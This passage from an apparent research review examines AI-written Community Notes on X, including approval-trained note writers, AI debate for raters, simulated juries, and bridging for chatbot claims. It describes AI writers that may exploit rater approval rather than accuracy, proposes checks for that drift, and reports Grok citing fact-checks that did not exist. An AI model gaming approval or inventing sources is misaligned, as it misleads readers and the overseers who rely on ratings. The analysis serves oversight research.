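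Training on approval can also narrow the choice of posts. On the largest feed, the Notable Post Model discards about 24% of the posts on which human writers got a note published. It learns from the success of all writers' notes, including the Community Writer's, so if the Community Writer avoids a subject, the model will have fewer successes on that subject to learn from and may rank such posts lower in future.

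X's quotas already give AI writers an incentive to avoid divisive subjects, and training them on ratings would strengthen it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes how DiResta built an AI writer to correct election rumours and found that accuracy and neutral wording don't guarantee publication.

Li and colleagues propose rewarding drafts that try a new style, framing or line of research, as well as drafts with high predicted scores. The Community Writer does a little of this experimenting. On a random 10% of posts, it could propose a Grok 4.20 note alongside CN Grok's. But both drafts first had to pass the same rejectors, so the experiment can't show whether raters would have liked the rejected notes.

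### Human writers and raters

Li and colleagues fear that if AI writers dominated the programme, volunteers would lose their sense of ownership and stop writing, and that the programme might then lose raters too. Success is already rare for people: only 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 qualified for X's "top writer" status, which requires a lifetime hit rate of at least 4% and at least ten more helpful notes than not helpful ones. X lets top writers see users' requests for notes and prioritises their notes when it asks people for ratings, so people who rarely succeed also get less help.

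R Street found that the number of notes people proposed held steady until March 2026. The Community Writer became dominant later, however. Keith Coleman of X told Indicator that Community Notes' most active users appreciate the AI notes and have asked for features for AI writers. But these users have stayed, so their opinions are weak evidence about people who have left or never joined.

According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, X launched Collaborative Notes in February 2026, with Grok writing the first drafts. People help revise these notes, which keeps them involved and lets them add what they know. But the first draft may determine which claim the note addresses and which sources people discuss. The arrangement also leaves fewer notes written independently of AI for future AI writers to learn from.

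The last risk is that AI writers propose more notes than people can rate. The Community Writer's filters directly address this risk and save raters effort. Miller and colleagues calculate that 29% of ratings on the Community Writer's notes go to notes that X publishes, compared with 17% for top writers. They argue that volunteers find it satisfying to rate a note that gets published and may therefore stay longer.

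These savings make the first two risks worse. To spare raters, the Community Writer has to predict which drafts they will approve and discard the rest, so raters see only drafts that resemble past successes. Li and colleagues suggest instead grouping nearly identical notes and showing raters a few that differ in substance. That would also save time, while leaving raters a real choice between notes.

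### When the platform owner is the main writer

Until autumn 2026, outsiders didn't know who ran the most successful AI writers. In May, Indicator said they belonged to a small group of hobbyists and researchers, and R Street wrote that their operators were unknown. Miller and colleagues then revealed in their paper that X ran the largest. DiResta and her co-authors at Indicator found that X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI-written notes in September.

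X's team replies that its AI writer, the Community Writer, gets no special treatment. It uses only the public interface, had to pass the same trial as any other AI writer, and has the same quotas. Its software is open source, and the same public algorithm scores its notes. Above all, only people rate notes, so X can't publish one simply because its own system wrote it.

Equal rules don't remove X's advantages, though. DiResta points out that X runs its own models and can afford to generate hundreds of thousands of drafts. Notes often cite posts on X, which X's engineers can search for free but outsiders must pay to access. DiResta's own AI writer had trouble reaching official election information because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. It often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same facts elsewhere.

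Some of the rules also favour whoever is already ahead. Developers get access to real-time ratings only if their AI writer's helpful notes from the past 90 days outnumber its not helpful ones by at least 100. Without real-time ratings, a developer can't run a deletion system like X's, because the public data arrive 48 hours late. X also prohibits developers from using its interface or content to train a foundation or frontier model, which may prevent them from building their own version of CN Grok. Miller and colleagues say X has released the Community Writer's code and prompts, but they don't mention releasing CN Grok.

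The Community Writer's success therefore doesn't prove that it writes better notes. DiResta found that about 9% of the notes from X's accounts were rated Helpful, counting deleted notes. That rate is similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers.

The concentration of note writing matters even if X's team acts in good faith. If Grok handles a subject badly or doesn't cover a language, that weakness will affect about half of all published notes. R Street warns that a few large operators could introduce a consistent slant, and that users would see far fewer notes if those operators stopped. Raters can reject slanted notes, but they can't easily notice a pattern in which posts never get notes. X also designs the scoring formula and the feeds, so the same company trains the main note writer and decides how its notes are scored. A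 separate body could oversee changes to the formula, or X could cap the share of notes from any one operator. A cap would reduce the number of published notes until other writers made up the difference.

### Signs that approval is drifting from accuracy

Higher approval alone can't show whether an AI writer is getting better at finding the truth or at pleasing raters. Several other measurements could:

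- **Accuracy at high predicted scores.** Experts would check notes without seeing their scores. If accuracy stops rising, or falls, among the drafts with the highest predicted scores, the AI writer is probably exploiting the reward. About 320 notes in each group would be enough to detect a fall from 97% to 92%.
- **Gains on claims that raters can't check.** Approval that rises faster for notes with technical or inaccessible sources than for notes with simple ones would be a warning, since false claims in the shopping experiment increased most when the truth was hidden.
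- **Approval that falls after people read the source.** X could ask a random group of raters to open the link before rating. If they like AI notes much less than other raters do, the wording is more convincing than the evidence.
- **Corrections of minor points.** Reviewers could identify a post's most harmful false claim and record whether the note addresses it. A falling share would suggest that AI writers are choosing what is easy to agree on.
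- **Accurate drafts among the rejects.** Experts could review a random sample of the drafts that the rejectors discarded and the notes that the Deletion Model withdrew. If these are as accurate as the published notes, the filters are selecting for something else.

Outsiders could start on the second and fourth checks with X's public data. For the others, X would have to release predicted scores and discarded drafts, or run the experiment on its own raters.

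## Using AI to help raters, or to predict them

X uses AI to write notes and to filter drafts, but leaves the rating to people. AI could also advise people who are rating a note, merge several proposed notes into one for them to rate, or predict their ratings so that fewer people need to rate. Bad advice can mislead raters, but they still decide the rating. If a platform relied on predictions alone, it could publish a note that no person had rated.

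### Advising raters

Li and colleagues suggest having two AI systems debate a note before a person rates it. One looks for misrepresented sources, contrary evidence and faulty logic, and the other defends the note. Critique would use only the first system. Debate depends on lies being easier to expose than to defend. For the note about a drug trial, an AI critic could explain in plain words why the statistical method was wrong, and raters who could not have found the mistake themselves might still recognise it.

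Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on people with opposed beliefs. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it, and asked them to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and answered the judge's questions. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned at random, so it was wrong about half the time. (The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.)

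Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. They first asked people a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and then a narrower question, which the AI systems argued about. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters for 92 judges and the single adviser for another 80. The table shows how often judges in the two studies chose the correct answer.

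| Judges | Before and after a debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Technology, correct general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Technology, mistaken general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

Debate improved accuracy in all four groups. In the technology study, the gains within each group could be due to chance, but the overall rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was significant. Only 4 of the 38 judges who started with the right answer abandoned it, while 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong one corrected it. If the debates had only made judges doubt themselves, more of them would have switched to the wrong answer. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and most judges with a mistaken general belief still gave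 the wrong answer.

The single adviser mainly raised confidence. In the technology study, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although their accuracy fell slightly. After debates, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose. Rahman and colleagues highlight that debate outperformed the adviser by 15.2 points among mainstream judges, but about half of that gap comes from the harm the adviser did.

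This harm matters for bridging because it affected both sides. When a mistaken adviser contradicted judges who started with the right answer, 61% of the mainstream judges and 39% of the sceptical ones abandoned that answer. If a platform showed all raters the same mistaken advice, it could move people on both sides towards the same error, and the scoring formula would count their agreement as evidence that the note was good.

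*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports less encouraging results for debate. People checked whether sentences were factually correct, with different kinds of AI help. Those who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence relied on it too much, and did worse than people without help when the AI was wrong. Debate and plain search results made no difference, possibly because people ignored them. A platform may therefore find it hard to design advice that raters use but don't simply follow.

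Debate also takes time. Sessions in the COVID-19 study lasted about 11 minutes on average, roughly seven times R Street's estimate of 90 seconds for an ordinary rating. If each person is right 63% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of seven unaided people will be right about 77% of the time, compared with 70% for one person after a debate. A platform short of ratings would therefore do better to ask more people in ordinary cases and use debate only for claims where it suspects most raters share a misconception.

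Carro and colleagues found a similar limit to voting. They grouped judges in threes and took the majority's answer, which was right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% afterwards. Voting could not fix mistakes that most judges made, but it worked better once the debates had corrected some of them. Letting judges discuss the debate together raised their confidence without improving their accuracy, which supports X's practice of collecting ratings separately.

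None of these experiments used real notes. Raters on X can follow a link or skip a note, and some want a particular side to win. An AI critic might help them find a real flaw or give them a better excuse for rejecting an accurate note.

### Merging notes

Sometimes several notes on a post each contain part of a good correction. For example, one post said that Joe Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. One proposed note said he lacked the authority, and another linked to his administration's actual plan, which was to remove medical debt from credit reports. Neither had enough support to be published.

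De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, built a system that merges such notes. Jay Baxter of X was one of the four authors. The system works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the post, different selections of its undecided notes, and the reasons raters gave for liking or disliking them. It writes 100 candidate notes.
2. A second model predicts how each member of a simulated jury would rate each candidate. The jurors represent real contributors, drawn at random from X's data.
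3. X's scoring formula turns the predicted ratings into a helpfulness score.
4. The system removes candidates that are biased, speculative or too long, or that contain a link missing from the original notes. It then picks the one with the highest score.

The prediction model learned from 2.1 million past ratings. It receives numerical summaries of the post and the note, plus the juror's generosity and rater factor, and estimates the probability of each possible rating. Suppose it gives a juror a 60% chance of rating a note helpful, 10% somewhat helpful and 30% not helpful. The system draws one rating at random with those odds. If it always chose the most likely rating, every juror like this one would rate the note helpful, and support would look unanimous. Drawing ratings at random reduced the average error in the predicted scores from 0.16 to 0.09.

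To test the merged notes, De and colleagues recruited 42 people in the United States, split equally between left and right. The participants compared merged notes with the best existing notes on 100 posts, without knowing which was which, and preferred the merged note 75.2% of the time. When they rated each note separately, the merged notes averaged 0.76 and the existing ones 0.58.

Most of this advantage probably came from merging the notes, not from the simulated jury, so a language model that only summarised the notes might have achieved much of it. The jury did help. In a follow-up test, 20 people preferred the jury's choice to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time.

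The experiment also shows how predictions can fail when a system uses them to choose among candidates. De and colleagues included only posts for which the simulated jury gave the merged note a score above 0.40, the level X requires. When they calculated scores from the participants' ratings, the merged notes averaged only 0.32. Part of the shortfall may be because each note had only about five ratings, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. But choosing the highest of 100 predictions also favours candidates that the model overrates. If two candidates are equally good and the model overrates only one, the system will pick that one.

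Nobody checked whether the merged notes were accurate. The ban on new links prevents some invented sources, but a merged note can still repeat an error from the originals or connect two true statements in a misleading way. Merged notes also arrive late, since the experiment waited until an hour after the third note on a post.

### Collaborative Notes

For X's Collaborative Notes, people contribute suggestions instead of finished notes, and Grok drafts and revises the text. The process starts when a contributor with top writer status makes a request. According to *X begins testing Collaborative Notes* (2026), the system decides before each update whether the new version would be a meaningful improvement.

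*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* examined all 19,146 versions that X had produced by 5 May 2026, covering 10,600 posts. About 40% of suggestions disputed a claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note. The system adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source, but about 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion. These adoption rates are approximate because the researchers used Grok to judge whether a new version reflected each suggestion.

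Later versions scored higher than first drafts, and revisions that responded to a disputed claim were associated with some of the largest gains. The study attributes the improvement to human feedback, but some of it may be chance. The system is most likely to replace low-rated drafts, and a draft with an unlucky first set of raters would tend to score better the next time even if its text hadn't changed. The lowest-scoring drafts improved the most, which fits either explanation. X could separate the two effects by showing some unchanged drafts to new raters.

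Only 1.8% of these notes became Helpful and were shown publicly, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. If the 1.8% counts each version separately, at most about 3.3% of the posts received a published Collaborative Note. The posts may have been harder to write notes for or less visible than average, since 76.5% of them had no other proposed note.

A shortage of raters is probably a large part of the problem. Collaborative Notes had a median of five raters, even counting all versions of a note together, while human notes had 23. The system treats each version as a new note, so revising a note resets the ratings it needs for publication to zero. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second.

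The study proposes carrying earlier ratings forward to a new version. Suppose that 25 people rated the first version, and that the ten who also rated the second rated it 0.2 higher on average. X could add 0.2 to the other 15 people's ratings instead of starting again. This would save effort, but those 15 ratings would be predictions, because those people had never read the new version.

### How much a predicted rating is worth

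A simulated jury is easier to use than a human one, but less informative than its size suggests. The prediction model in *Supernotes* scored 0.85 on a standard measure of how well it distinguished helpful from less helpful ratings, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. When a post had several competing notes, the simulated jury picked the one with the highest real score 70% of the time. For posts with more than three notes, it did so 49% of the time.

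Human ratings in the experiment cost roughly 19 to 27 cents each. Participants earned $15 an hour and took a median of 25.5 minutes, which comes to about $6.40 per person. Each person rated 24 notes in the main comparison and ten more that helped place them on the political axis. The lower figure counts all 34 ratings, and the higher one leaves out the extra ten. Both include pay for time spent on other questions, but not the recruitment company's fees.

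One can compare this price with the simulated jury's average error of 0.09. In the test by Goyal and colleagues, single ratings typically differed from the model's predictions by about 0.29. If such differences are independent and follow a bell curve, the average error from k human ratings is about 0.23/√k:

| Basis for the score | Average error | Payment to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated jury | 0.09 | None |
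| 7 human ratings | 0.09 | $1.30–$1.90 |
| 20 human ratings | 0.05 | $3.80–$5.30 |
| 57 human ratings | 0.03 | $10.70–$15.10 |

By this estimate, the simulated jury gives about as much information as seven human ratings. The comparison is rough because the real scores used to test the jury also contained some chance error, and X's raters are unpaid. Adding more simulated jurors would not improve the jury's estimate much, since they all depend on the same prediction model. More human ratings would keep adding information, except about mistakes that people share.

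An error of 0.09 is acceptable for sorting drafts, but large for deciding which to publish. A note with a true score of 0.31 could appear to reach 0.40. The error is likely to be larger for notes that an AI writer has optimised against the predictor, as the merged notes' lower human scores suggest.

Another option is to ask an AI system for its own judgment of a note. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of real participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for people. But they agreed with the people they imitated on only about two-thirds of claims, compared with half expected by chance. Giving the AI judges these backgrounds improved agreement after sessions with a single adviser, but not after debates. An AI judge may be useful for catching errors, but its verdict should not count as the approval of the people it imitates.

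AI judges can also make the same mistakes as each other. Carro and colleagues assigned different beliefs to copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and had them judge debates in panels. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels of different models, but not in panels of copies. The mixed panels also had more varied backgrounds, so the improvement may not have come only from using different models.

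### When one family of models writes, advises and predicts

X already uses Grok both to write the Community Writer's drafts and, in the Helpfulness Rejector, to predict whether raters will approve them. Miller and colleagues report that the system collects five predictions for each draft. Repeating the prediction reduces random variation, but if Grok has learned something false, all five predictions may reflect it.

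Suppose Grok wrongly treats a sound study as retracted. It drafts a note saying so, and the Helpfulness Rejector makes the same mistake and lets the draft through. If X also used Grok to advise raters, it might tell them that the note was well supported. Their approval would then enter the data that X uses to train the next writer and predictor. X doesn't currently advise raters this way, but Keith Coleman told Engadget that Collaborative Notes are also a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback".

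A predictor's mistakes can also go unnoticed. If it wrongly rejects a good draft, nobody rates that draft, so the mistake never appears in the data and the predictor may look accurate on the notes that remain. Li and colleagues accept that AI assistants could make the same errors as AI writers, and propose debate as one protection. Debate between two copies of one model would help less if both copies made the same mistake.

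To detect these problems, X would need to keep some human ratings that its AI systems had not influenced. It could send a random sample of rejected drafts to raters. If about 10% of rejected drafts deserved approval, a sample of 400 with 20 ratings each would let X estimate that share to within about three percentage points. At the pay rates above, those 8,000 ratings would cost between $1,500 and $2,100.

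If X introduced AI advice, it could also randomly withhold the advice from some raters. Suppose 70% of raters approved Grok's notes without advice and 75% did with it, while the advice made no difference to ratings of other writers' notes. This would suggest that the adviser favoured notes from its own model family. About 1,250 ratings of Grok's notes in each group would be enough to detect this difference, if the ratings were independent.

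X would have to keep these ratings out of training, or the models could learn to fit them too. The sample should include notes by people and by other companies' models, to test whether the predictor works equally well on all of them. Miller and colleagues already take a step in this direction by excluding the Community Writer's own notes when they test the model that chooses posts for it.

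## Applying the design to the claims of AI systems

Suppose the developer of a popular chatbot decides to copy Community Notes so that a diverse public can judge the chatbot's contested answers. One user asks whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. The chatbot replies that the US federal minimum is $7.25 an hour, that most studies find small job losses, and that an increase would be worth it. The developer has to choose which claims to submit, who rates them, how to learn the raters' views, what score counts as approval, and what to do with a verdict. X has made each of these choices, but for notes that many people can see.

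### Choosing the claims

A note usually makes one point about one post, but a chatbot answer may make ten points, so the developer has to split each answer into separate claims. Otherwise, someone who accepts an answer's $7.25 figure but rejects its recommendation can only give the whole answer a middling rating, which doesn't show which part they rejected.

Each claim also needs a source that raters can open. Wack and Warren examined Grok's public replies to people who asked whether a post was true. Only 30.4% of the replies named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence.

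Many requests to AI systems produce no claims to rate. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sorted 169,137 public requests to Grok from spring 2025. People wanted information in 36.6% of them and asked Grok to verify a claim in 17.8%. The rest included jokes, casual chat and requests for images, and the developer can leave these out of the rating.

X finds posts to correct largely through users' requests for notes. This works less well in a private chat, because a user who gets a wrong answer often has no reason to suspect it, and nobody else sees it. The developer could instead select claims by how much harm they might do, as professional fact-checkers do. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, uses AI tools to narrow more than 200,000 possible claims a day to about 30, then predicts which of those could do the most harm. Such a filter will miss kinds of error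 it wasn't designed to find, so the developer should also select some claims at random.

Taking a claim out of a private conversation protects the user but can change its meaning. "This dose is safe" may be true for the adult who asked and false for a child. Raters would need the relevant details without anything that could identify the user.

The developer would also want raters to confirm correct claims, which Community Notes does badly. X never shows notes that call a post accurate, even though roughly half of the posts that users ask Grok about seem to be true. Until March 2022, these notes could also get a status, but X paused this because raters often replied that the post didn't need a note. For a chatbot, it would make more sense to ask raters whether a claim is accurate and fairly stated than whether it is helpful. But X's results come from asking about helpfulness, so they may not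 apply to a different question.

### Finding raters

Volunteers on X mostly rate notes on posts that many people have seen. Chatbot answers have no comparable audience. Even Grok's public replies rarely reach anyone except the person who asked, according to Bobek and colleagues. Note writers also pay little attention to replies in general. Wack and Warren looked at 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check and found a displayed note on only one.

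The developer would therefore have to recruit a panel and assign claims to its members. As with X's population-sampled ratings, a coordinated group couldn't choose what it rates, but members may know little about a subject. The panel would also need people from different sides in every language the chatbot serves, and most of the requests in the study by Bobek and colleagues were not in English.

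For some subjects, the developer could recruit experts. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians graded 222 answers from each of four chatbots on a scale from 1 to 5. Average grades ranged from 3.38 for Llama to 4.02 for Claude. Members of the public could have judged the clarity of those answers, but few could have judged their safety.

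Experts disagree too, so the developer would still need a way to combine their ratings. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, about as often as Grok-3 agreed with one of them (57.9%). So replacing the public with a single expert would not give the developer a reliable answer on contested claims.

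### Learning where raters stand

The bridging formula places raters by comparing their ratings of the same texts. If 10,000 panel members each rated 20 claims picked at random from a million, about nine in ten of the rated claims would have only one rater, so the software would have almost nothing to compare.

X avoids this problem because its raters build up long histories. The 42,521 people in Li and Bakker's field study contributed only 2.5 ratings each on average, but the researchers could still sort them by political leaning because X had already estimated their rater factors from other notes. A new panel has no such history, so the developer should start by having every member rate the same set of claims.

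The choice of claims for the panel to rate largely determines which disagreement the software finds. Claims about immigration and elections would probably divide the panel by politics, while claims about medicine or programming might divide it by expertise. This matters because the formula gives each side of the main divide nearly a veto.

Take a panel in which 80% are novices and 20% are experts, with the same proportions on the political left and right. The novices approve a false claim that sounds right, and the experts reject it. The opposite happens with a true claim that sounds wrong. As in the earlier examples, μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone, the two sides of the axis are at +0.6 and −0.6, and there are no penalties:

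| Claim | Score if the axis is politics | Score if the axis is expertise |
|---|---|---|
| False, approved only by novices | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| True, approved only by experts | 0.00 | 0.30 |

If the axis is political, the false claim easily passes X's threshold of 0.40, because the experts are a small minority on each side. If the axis is expertise, the experts can block the false claim, but the novices can also block the true one. The two claims then get the same score, because the formula has no information about which side knows more. The developer could find out which side does by testing raters on questions with known answers, and give more weight to those who do well, but whoever wrote the test would have some control over the verdicts.

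Some claims, such as a difficult proof or a long program, are too technical for anyone on the panel to judge. More ratings wouldn't help, because of the shared error described earlier.

### Setting a threshold

X can be cautious because an unpublished note stays out of public view, but a chatbot's answer reaches the user before anyone rates it. Verdicts on X typically take about six hours. At that speed, a verdict on a chatbot's answer would come too late for the person who asked and could only help people who ask about the same thing later.

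The developer also can't simply copy X's threshold of 0.40, which X uses for ratings of helpfulness and together with its own penalties. It would be better to have experts check what share of a sample of claims at each score is accurate. If approving a false claim does nine times as much harm as failing to approve a true one, the developer should approve only at scores where at least 90% of the checked claims are accurate.

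X gives the same status to notes that few people have rated and notes on which many disagree. A chatbot should separate the two, because later users may want to know when many people on both sides have rated a claim and still disagree, but there is nothing useful to report about a claim that only three people have rated.

### Labels, corrections and training

Labels are easier to reverse than any other use of a verdict. When the chatbot repeats a claim, it could show the verdict and the source beside the claim. Software would have to recognise the claim when it is worded differently, and would sometimes get this wrong. For reused notes on X, Li and colleagues raise the possibility of marking a note as adapted and letting users vote against the match without voting against the note. Labels also need expiry dates. The $7.25 figure, for example, would become wrong as soon as a new minimum wage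 took effect.

The developer should keep unfinished verdicts away from the chatbot. That's Nonsense reported in *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* that after someone proposed the false note about MSNBC's video of crowds in Boston, Grok spent much of a week telling users that the footage was from 2017. Grok cited the unapproved note and "multiple fact-checks" that didn't exist.

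Verdicts can also lead to corrections, but raters would have to give reasons, as they do for X's Collaborative Notes, because a rejection alone doesn't show what is wrong with a claim. DiResta describes one such note on a post with 2.9 million views about the Los Angeles election. In the first version, the AI system confirmed that a screenshot matched what news sites had briefly shown, but didn't check whether Spencer Pratt had received no votes in the update. Later versions were accurate, and raters had not approved the mistaken ones, so in this case the process kept an error from the public while the AI system revised the note.

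Training on verdicts affects the most answers, including those that nobody has rated. It is also the riskiest use, because a model trained on mistaken approvals may repeat the same kind of error across many subjects, while a mistaken label affects only one claim. A careful developer would start with labels and train on verdicts only for kinds of claims where experts had checked approved claims and found them usually accurate.

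### How many ratings this would take

Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings of 2,946 notes, or about 37 per note. If a chatbot made a million contested claims a day and each needed that many ratings, the developer would need 37 million ratings a day. At the practical minimum of ten ratings per claim, it would need 10 million.

R Street counted about 35.5 million ratings on X between September 2025 and late March 2026, or roughly 174,000 a day. At 37 ratings per claim, one million AI claims a day would need 37 million ratings, more than X's volunteers gave in almost seven months. At 90 seconds per rating, that would take 925,000 hours a day, or 250,000 hours if each claim received only the minimum of ten ratings.

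Both estimates are probably low. The human notes alone in Li and Bakker's study averaged 110 ratings, so the notes received more ratings than the analysis used. Ten ratings are enough only when almost everyone approves, which is unlikely for contested claims.

Rating fewer claims changes the total far more than getting by with fewer ratings per claim:

| Claims that people rate | Number per day | Ratings at 37 each | Ratings at ten each |
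|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 1,000,000 | 37 million | 10 million |
| New claims, if 90% match an earlier verdict | 100,000 | 3.7 million | 1 million |
| New claims, if 99% match | 10,000 | 370,000 | 100,000 |
| A random sample | 1,000 | 37,000 | 10,000 |
| The most harmful, at Full Fact's ratio | 150 | 5,550 | 1,500 |

A random sample of 1,000 claims would show what share of all claims raters approve, to within about three percentage points. The same sample size would work as well for a billion claims as for a million. But if a chatbot made a million claims a day, 999,000 of them would go unrated, and the sample would usually miss rare errors. If one claim in 10,000 were dangerous, the chatbot would make about 100 such claims a day, and the sample would include at least one of them on only about one day in ten.

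Reusing verdicts covers far more answers, but the matching has to be very accurate. The system that Arora and colleagues tested got 27.4% of its matches wrong. At that error rate, if software matched 99% of a million claims a day to earlier verdicts, about 271,000 answers a day would carry the wrong label.

A workable plan would combine these methods. Each day, the developer could submit 1,000 random claims and the 3,000 new claims that could do the most harm. At 37 ratings each, they would need 148,000 ratings a day, slightly fewer than X's volunteers provide. Panel members would probably want payment, though. At the 19 to 27 cents per rating that De and colleagues' experiment implies, the plan would cost about $28,000 to $40,000 a day.

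Public requests to check facts are fewer, but rating all the answers would still strain X's volunteers. Indicator reports that Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, received an estimated total of almost 1.4 million such requests between March and September 2025, or roughly 7,000 a day. Rating every answer ten times would take about 40% as many ratings as X's volunteers now give, and rating each one 37 times would take about 150% as many.

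### Notes on AI output so far

Contributors on X already propose notes about the output of AI systems, though mostly about pictures and videos. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts involving misleading images or video. They found that 36.2% of posts with AI-generated video had a note that reached a verdict, compared with about 30% of posts with edited or falsely captioned video. For AI-generated video, 81.4% of the verdicts were Helpful, compared with about 71% for the other two kinds.

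The median time to the first note on an AI-generated video was 11.3 hours, about two hours longer than for a falsely captioned one. The advantage in reaching a verdict almost disappeared for still images. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI-generated media still have visible flaws that settle the question once someone points them out. They also found that detection software became less accurate on newer images, and raters may also lose their advantage as the flaws become harder to see.

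These figures probably make raters look better than they are. Chrysidis and colleagues identified AI-generated media partly from what the notes said, so a fake that no one recognised could easily be missing from the data. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) has a similar limitation, because it counted a post as AI-generated only if a Helpful note referred to AI-generated content. Deciding whether a video is real is also simpler than judging a chatbot's explanation of the evidence on wages.

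Notes about chatbot answers are harder to evaluate. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2025) preserves a note proposed in January 2025 on a post about a response from Grok. The note's writer said other users couldn't get the same response and the results appeared to be fabricated. But chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so failing to reproduce an answer doesn't prove that someone invented it. A developer could solve this by giving each submitted answer a public link that confirms what the chatbot wrote.

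Another *Birdwatch Note* in the same archive argued that Grok was probably hallucinating (making something up) and linked to a general article about why language models do this. The article gives readers a reason to be careful with any chatbot, but doesn't show whether this answer was wrong.

Some writers also use one AI system's output as evidence about another's. Chrysidis and colleagues found that when notes on misleading images named a specific AI tool, it was Grok 46.8% of the time, and the notes often linked to Grok's replies. If the developer's panel relied on AI output in this way, its ratings would no longer be an independent check. The instructions should ask raters to open the original source instead of consulting a chatbot.

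### Other ways of combining public judgment

The Habermas Machine, an AI system that Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, helps a group write a joint statement instead of judging an existing text. Members write their opinions, and a language model drafts 16 possible statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting method called the Schulze rule picks a winner. The system does this four times, the members rank the four winners, and the Schulze rule picks the final statement. In a test with a citizens' assembly, members' views moved closer together.

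In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the Schulze rule lets a slim majority override everyone else. Suppose 99 of 100 drafts are neutral summaries that everyone considers interchangeable, and the other insults a minority. The rule picks the insulting draft if 51% of the group slightly prefer it.

They propose choosing only from the *proportional veto core*, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. The core contains the statements that no group can block. The smaller a group is, the more alternatives its members must all prefer to a statement before they can block it. A group with 30% of the people must prefer more than 70% of the alternatives, and a group with 2% more than 98%. In the example, a minority of 2% could block the insulting draft because it prefers the other 99.

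Bridging doesn't offer this protection to every minority. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of each political side, and everyone else approves a claim that insults it. Under the same assumptions as before, the claim would score 0.70. The formula protects people who are close together on the axis it has learned, and this minority is split between the two sides.

A simple procedure finds a statement in or near the core. The software generates a set of drafts, and randomly chosen people take turns removing the draft they like least until one remains. Chooi and colleagues tested a related veto rule on 100 simulated voters and 100 statements, both produced by a language model. The rule was given only 20 of each. They measured how far the definition of the core had to be loosened, as a share of voters, before no group could block the chosen statement. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for the veto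 rule, 0.0108 for the Schulze rule and 0.0865 for choosing the statement with the most first-place votes.

Real people may be less consistent than simulated ones. To guarantee a statement within 0.10 of the core with 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 10,800 drafts, and the first person would have to pick the worst of them all. The result also depends on which model writes the drafts, since the size of a group's veto depends on the alternatives.

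The same experiments give a reason not to rely on the chatbot's guess about what a divided public would accept. When the language model wrote a compromise on abortion from the topic alone, the slack was 0.0103 for the general population but 0.2775 for a population of conservatives.

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used public judgment at an earlier stage. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them through Polis, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. This approach needs far fewer votes than rating answers every day, because people judge the rules once. But a rule that the chatbot should be accurate doesn't settle whether a particular answer is accurate.

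*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) examines which options should receive a society's consent, including limits on what autonomous systems may do. It separates three reasons for refusing consent: an option has too little support, it overrides a minority, or a decisively better option exists. A helpfulness score partly reflects the first two but not the third, because raters judge each text separately. A developer could check for the third by having raters compare several versions of a contested answer.

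All of these methods find what people can accept, so none can replace a check on accuracy. They are most useful when a question has no single correct answer, such as how a chatbot should describe the two sides of the abortion debate.

### Claims that suit the method and claims that do not

The three claims about the minimum wage need different treatment. Software can check the $7.25 figure against an official page, so rating it would waste people's time. Whether an increase would be worth it depends on values, so the chatbot would do better to explain the main positions, perhaps in wording a panel helped choose. The claim that most studies find small job losses best suits bridging. Raters from both sides could read a review of the research and judge whether the chatbot had summarised it fairly, although most of them couldn't judge whether the studies themselves were sound.

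The method generally suits claims that many users will encounter, that stay true for at least several days, and that an ordinary reader can check against a publicly available source. People on different sides should also care about the answer, because each side then has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Examples include claims about whether a politician said the words in a quotation, what a bill would change, whether a chart leaves out important years, and whether a summary of a court ruling is fair.

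It suits other claims badly:
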